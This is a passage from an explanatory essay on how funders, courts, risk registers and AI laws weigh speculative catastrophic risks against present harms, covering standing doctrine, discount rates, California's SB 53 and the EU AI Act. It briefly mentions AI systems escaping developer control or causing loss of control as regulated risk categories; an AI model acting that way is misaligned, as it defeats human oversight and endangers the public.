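Negotiation also stops one theory from dominating just because the stakes are higher under that theory. The main rival method weights each theory's verdict by one's confidence in the theory. Somebody only 10% confident in counting expected deaths would then still credit Programme B with averting 80,000, enough to overwhelm Programme A if the theories share a scale. Even so, *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* tentatively concludes that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of the rival method.

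Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, objects to fixed annual budgets without needing a common scale for lives saved and extinction risk. Suppose moving $1 million from health to preventing catastrophes this year would save 10 fewer lives but lower the risk of extinction by another 4 in a billion. Next year, when different projects are available, moving $1 million back would save 30 more lives but give up a reduction of 2 in a billion. Making both moves would save 20 more lives and lower the risk by a further 2 in a billion. Fixed annual budgets rule this out, although the result is better by the standards of both outlooks.

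Allowing loans between the budgets would solve the problem. Sempere considers this a patch, because the exchange rate would depend on how stubbornly each side negotiated. Sempere would rather have funders estimate relative values directly, but calls the estimates for speculative long-term work very rudimentary. Until they improve, a funder can rarely tell which loans would benefit both sides, so fixing the budgets loses less value in practice than in the example.

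### Suing over a harm that has not happened

American federal courts draw a stricter line between speculative and concrete harms. To sue, a person must have *standing*, which requires a concrete injury of their own that is actual or imminent. The injury must result from the defendant's conduct, and the court must be able to provide some remedy.

In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency had compared only first and last names when it marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The Supreme Court allowed 1,853 of them to sue for damages over the agency's failure to keep accurate files, because the agency had sent misleading reports on them to businesses. The other 6,332 could not, because the agency had not sent their files to anyone during the period at issue. The court likened those files to an insulting letter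 left in a desk drawer.

The 6,332 people argued that the agency had exposed them to a risk. The court compared them to a woman who drives home a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver. If she arrives safely, she has no grounds to sue. Someone exposed to a risk can, however, ask a court to prevent the harm in advance if the risk is "sufficiently imminent and substantial". A speculative risk can therefore support an order to stop doing something more easily than a claim for money.

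Courts can hear cases about catastrophic risks, even when the harm would be widely shared. In the Supreme Court case *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), Massachusetts challenged the EPA's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. Seas had risen by 10 to 20 centimetres over the twentieth century and were eroding the state's coastline, much of which the state owned. The court held that a harm can be concrete even if many others suffer it, and that a measure can be worth ordering even if it solves only part of the problem. It also gave Massachusetts special consideration as a state. Justice Stevens, quoted in the Constitutional Law Reporter (2020), wrote that the risk of catastrophic harm, "though remote, is nevertheless real".

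Walter Wagner sued over the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, because he feared that it would destroy the Earth. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the Ninth Circuit rejected his case because a speculative fear is not an injury. The judges added that the American government did not control the collider, so a ruling against the government would not have stopped the experiments. The decision is not binding precedent, but it shows how a claim about extinction can fail all three parts of the test for standing (injury, causation and redress).

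Claims about future climate damage still fail in this way. In April 2026 the Ninth Circuit dismissed *G.B. v. USEPA* (2026), in which eighteen minors challenged how federal agencies discount future costs and benefits. They argued that discounting favours adults over children and lets companies emit more greenhouse gas. As Adler notes in *Ninth Circuit Dismisses Kids Climate Case Against Discounting in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2026), the judges did not decide whether discounting violates the constitution. They found the causal chain from discounting to the children's injuries "too speculative and tenuous" (quoted in Climate Case Chart's *Genesis B. v. EPA*). Bloomberg Government's *Trump Defeats Youth in Climate Change Suit on Energy Policy* (2026) reports a similar result in June, when young plaintiffs could not show that three presidential orders had caused the decisions they feared.

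The Supreme Court justifies standing, the rule that plaintiffs must show a concrete injury, on the ground that elected governments rather than uninjured people should decide which breaches of the law to pursue. The rule's official purpose is therefore administrative, and it does not make a speculative death count for less. But it gives present harms an extra route to a remedy. Someone denied a loan by a biased algorithm can go to court as well as to a legislator, while someone who fears extinction will usually have only the legislator.

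### Discount rates and risk registers

The eighteen minors mainly challenged Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance on cost-benefit analysis, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Ninth Circuit Rejects Youth Challenge to Federal Regulatory Accounting Policies*. Under the 2003 version, agencies should calculate results with discount rates of 3% and 7% a year. A revision in November 2023 replaced these with a main rate of 2%, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to withdraw the revision and reinstate the 2003 version.

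The change matters a great deal for distant harms. At a 2% discount rate, preventing one death now is worth as much as preventing about 2.7 deaths 50 years from now, compared with 29 at 7%. The circular has no separate category for speculative risks, and discounting barely reduces the weight of a catastrophe that could happen next year.

The 2003 circular also suggests what to do when nobody can estimate a benefit. Analysts can work out how large the benefit would have to be to justify the rule's cost, and officials can then judge whether a benefit of that size is plausible. The same method gave the break-even risk of 1 in 80,000 for Programme B. It lets analysts include speculative risks in the comparison without estimating their probability.

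The UK's National Risk Register, a public list of emergencies the government plans for, uses separate scales for likelihood and impact. In the 2023 edition, the lowest of five likelihood levels covers chances below 0.2%, and the highest covers chances above 25%. Officials estimate the chance of a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which excludes the most extreme possibilities, over five years for accidents and natural hazards and over two years for deliberate attacks.

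A 1% risk of extinction over ten years is about 0.5% over five, which would fall in the second-lowest likelihood level. It would get the highest impact score, but that score starts at just over 1,000 deaths, so a disaster that killed 1,100 people would get the same impact score as one that killed everyone in Britain.

This is a serious flaw if officials use the register to decide how much to spend, but they mainly use it to plan. Managers preparing a hospital for 1,100 deaths need to know that its wards could overflow, but they don't need a score that distinguishes that toll from extinction. The register also separates emergencies from chronic problems, which officials assess elsewhere. They would class Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe as a chronic problem at first, and as an emergency only when the power failed.

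Companies and engineers also use thresholds of acceptable risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard sequence, in which managers decide how much risk is acceptable before they estimate how much there is. A safety goal might be that no single failure should cause a death. Setting the limit first makes it harder for a company to change it after seeing an inconvenient result. But most AI-specific standards predate general-purpose systems and address narrower ones.

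### Precaution in international law

The best-known international statement of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration. It forbids governments from using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. The declaration is not itself a binding treaty.

This is a weak version of the principle. It is more about how to classify evidence than how to rank harms, because its reference to cost means officials must still compare programmes.

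Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue for a stronger duty, under which states would have to regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction even though scientists do not agree on its probability. They base this duty on the human right to life and on precaution, which they contend has become a general principle of international law that applies beyond the environment.

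Lawyers still dispute what the precautionary principle requires, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge. Their argument starts from the claim that the risk of extinction is generally agreed to be above zero, but the same is true of almost any imaginable event, so a court would need some idea of which possibilities are credible. The right to life would not put extinction first, since it also protects people whom malaria or polluted air will kill this year. It could oblige a state to act on each danger without settling how much the state must do.

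### Two legal definitions of an AI catastrophe

California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risks in 2024 but signed a narrower one, SB 53, in September 2025. Under the law, a risk is catastrophic if a developer's most advanced models could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping someone make a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

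SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths is a hundred-millionth of the 5 billion that Shulman and Thornley require for a global catastrophe. At $10 million per life, 50 deaths amount to $500 million, half the law's threshold for property damage. But the exact numbers matter less than they would in a budget, because SB 53 uses them to define which risks it covers, not to rank catastrophes against other harms. It requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage the covered risks and to report serious safety incidents.

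The single-incident requirement has a larger effect. If an AI system's poor medical advice killed one person in each of 1,000 towns, the deaths would probably fall outside the definition, although a cyberattack that killed 51 people in one hospital could fall within it. Legislators had a practical reason for the requirement, since a company can report an incident more easily than a trend, but it leaves harms that build up over many incidents to other laws.

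The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, covers both speculative risks and present harms. It bans some uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and sets detailed requirements for others, including assessing people's creditworthiness. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models have further duties because those models may pose "systemic risks", a category that covers large-scale threats to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

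Druzin and colleagues object that the act does not directly confront extinction, although it requires people to be able to stop high-risk systems. A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 goes further. It requires developers of the most capable models to assess four risks in every case (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation) and to look for others, including risks to fundamental rights. One assessment can therefore cover both discrimination and loss of control, but the developer does not have to state how much discrimination would be as bad as a loss of control.

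Most of these European categories manage risks by matching duties to kinds of system, but the bans also express a value. A city cannot justify a prohibited form of social scoring by showing that it would save money for pandemic defences. Here the law keeps people's rights against present wrongs out of the trade-off.

### Whose values define a catastrophe

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) argues that a small and unusual group has decided what counts as an "existential risk". It traces the field's founding ideas to three beliefs, which together it calls the "techno-utopian approach": that technology should take people beyond their biological limits, that more happy lives always make the world better, and that the distant future should often come first.

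Few people appear to hold all three beliefs. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified as consequentialists, and only some of those would accept the second belief. A 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, whose members want to enhance human abilities, found that 90% of respondents were men. The main research centres are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and very rich donors provide much of the money.

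Cremer and Kemp are concerned that the values decide what counts as a danger, though they do not claim that an unpopular view must be false. Under Bostrom's original definition, humanity could live fairly and sustainably for a billion years and still suffer an existential catastrophe, because it had stopped developing technology. Most people would find it odd to put that future in the same category as a nuclear war that killed everyone.

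Values can also influence the choice of remedy. Cremer and Kemp point out that Ord rates AI as the largest existential risk but recommends research on making it safe, rather than delaying it or putting it under democratic control. Someone who does not think humanity needs advanced AI to fulfil its potential might prefer to do without it. Bostrom has discussed extreme surveillance as a protection against dangerous technologies, but some people would consider such surveillance a catastrophe in itself.

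One proposal is to study how likely a catastrophe is separately from why extinction would be bad and what future would be good. This separation is descriptive, and it helps in practice because people who disagree about whether unborn generations matter could still use the same estimate of how many living people an engineered pandemic might kill.

Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit test is one reply to the objection about values. It defines a global catastrophe by a number of deaths and values prevention by what living people would pay to reduce their own risk, so a voter who doesn't care about transhumanism or the distant future could accept it.

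The reply answers the charge that concern about extinction depends on techno-utopian values, but cost-benefit analysis also involves value judgments. Analysts must decide whether foreigners count, how much to discount the future and whether poorer people's lower willingness to pay should matter. Shulman and Thornley also rely partly on estimates from Ord, whom Cremer and Kemp criticize. Cremer and Kemp doubt the survey evidence behind his figure for AI. Using a common unit cannot resolve that doubt, though asking a wider range of experts might help.

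Wider participation would not necessarily move money towards present harms. Citizens might turn out to want less spent on preventing extinction, or to prefer stopping a dangerous technology to paying researchers to make it safe.

### Measures that serve both aims, and measures that do not

Legislators can avoid much of the argument when a single rule reduces both kinds of danger. Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) argue in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that many AI rules do this. *Red teaming*, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, can reveal both that a model produces abusive text and that it contains dangerous information. Making companies pay for accidents with self-driving cars gives them a reason to test other systems carefully. If legislators pass a law requiring government checks before release, even if their concern is discrimination,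 they can amend it when a more dangerous system appears.

Tokson and colleagues also argue that warnings of catastrophe may win support from people who care little about privacy, while evidence of present harm gives legislators a reason to act now. They don't measure either effect, but the experiments on public opinion give little reason to expect the opposite effects.

Even under a shared rule, a red team with 100 days can spend them all testing for biased answers or all testing whether a model would help someone build a weapon. If a law requires testing without saying what to test, the company chooses, so a law meant to address one risk may in practice address the other. Regulators can reduce this problem by naming both subjects, as the European code does.

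Other measures bring the aims into conflict. Tokson and colleagues count it as an advantage that rules on present harms might discourage open-source AI, which is hard to regulate. Nobody can withdraw a model once thousands of people have copied it. But Richards and colleagues warned that limits on open models can also hinder transparency and competition. The same restriction could therefore lower a speculative risk while making present harms worse.

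Monitoring creates a similar conflict. A company that checks users' conversations may catch someone trying to make a pathogen, but it has to read or scan everyone else's conversations too. Stronger privacy rules could prevent the company from finding the rare dangerous user. Legislators can reduce this conflict, but not remove it, by limiting who sees the records and how long the company keeps them.

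The clearest case is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain traits that might lead to it, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal department for the technology. Congress has not passed it.

The ban would do nothing for someone denied credit by an existing model, though the new department might. The ban could also delay medical advances. If that delay caused a million deaths, the ban would reduce expected deaths among the 8 billion people now alive only if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. Separate budgets cannot settle whether to impose the ban, because Congress cannot half-ban a technology to satisfy each outlook in proportion. But Congress could vote on the department and the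 ban separately, since people who disagree about extinction may still agree that somebody should inspect the systems already in use.
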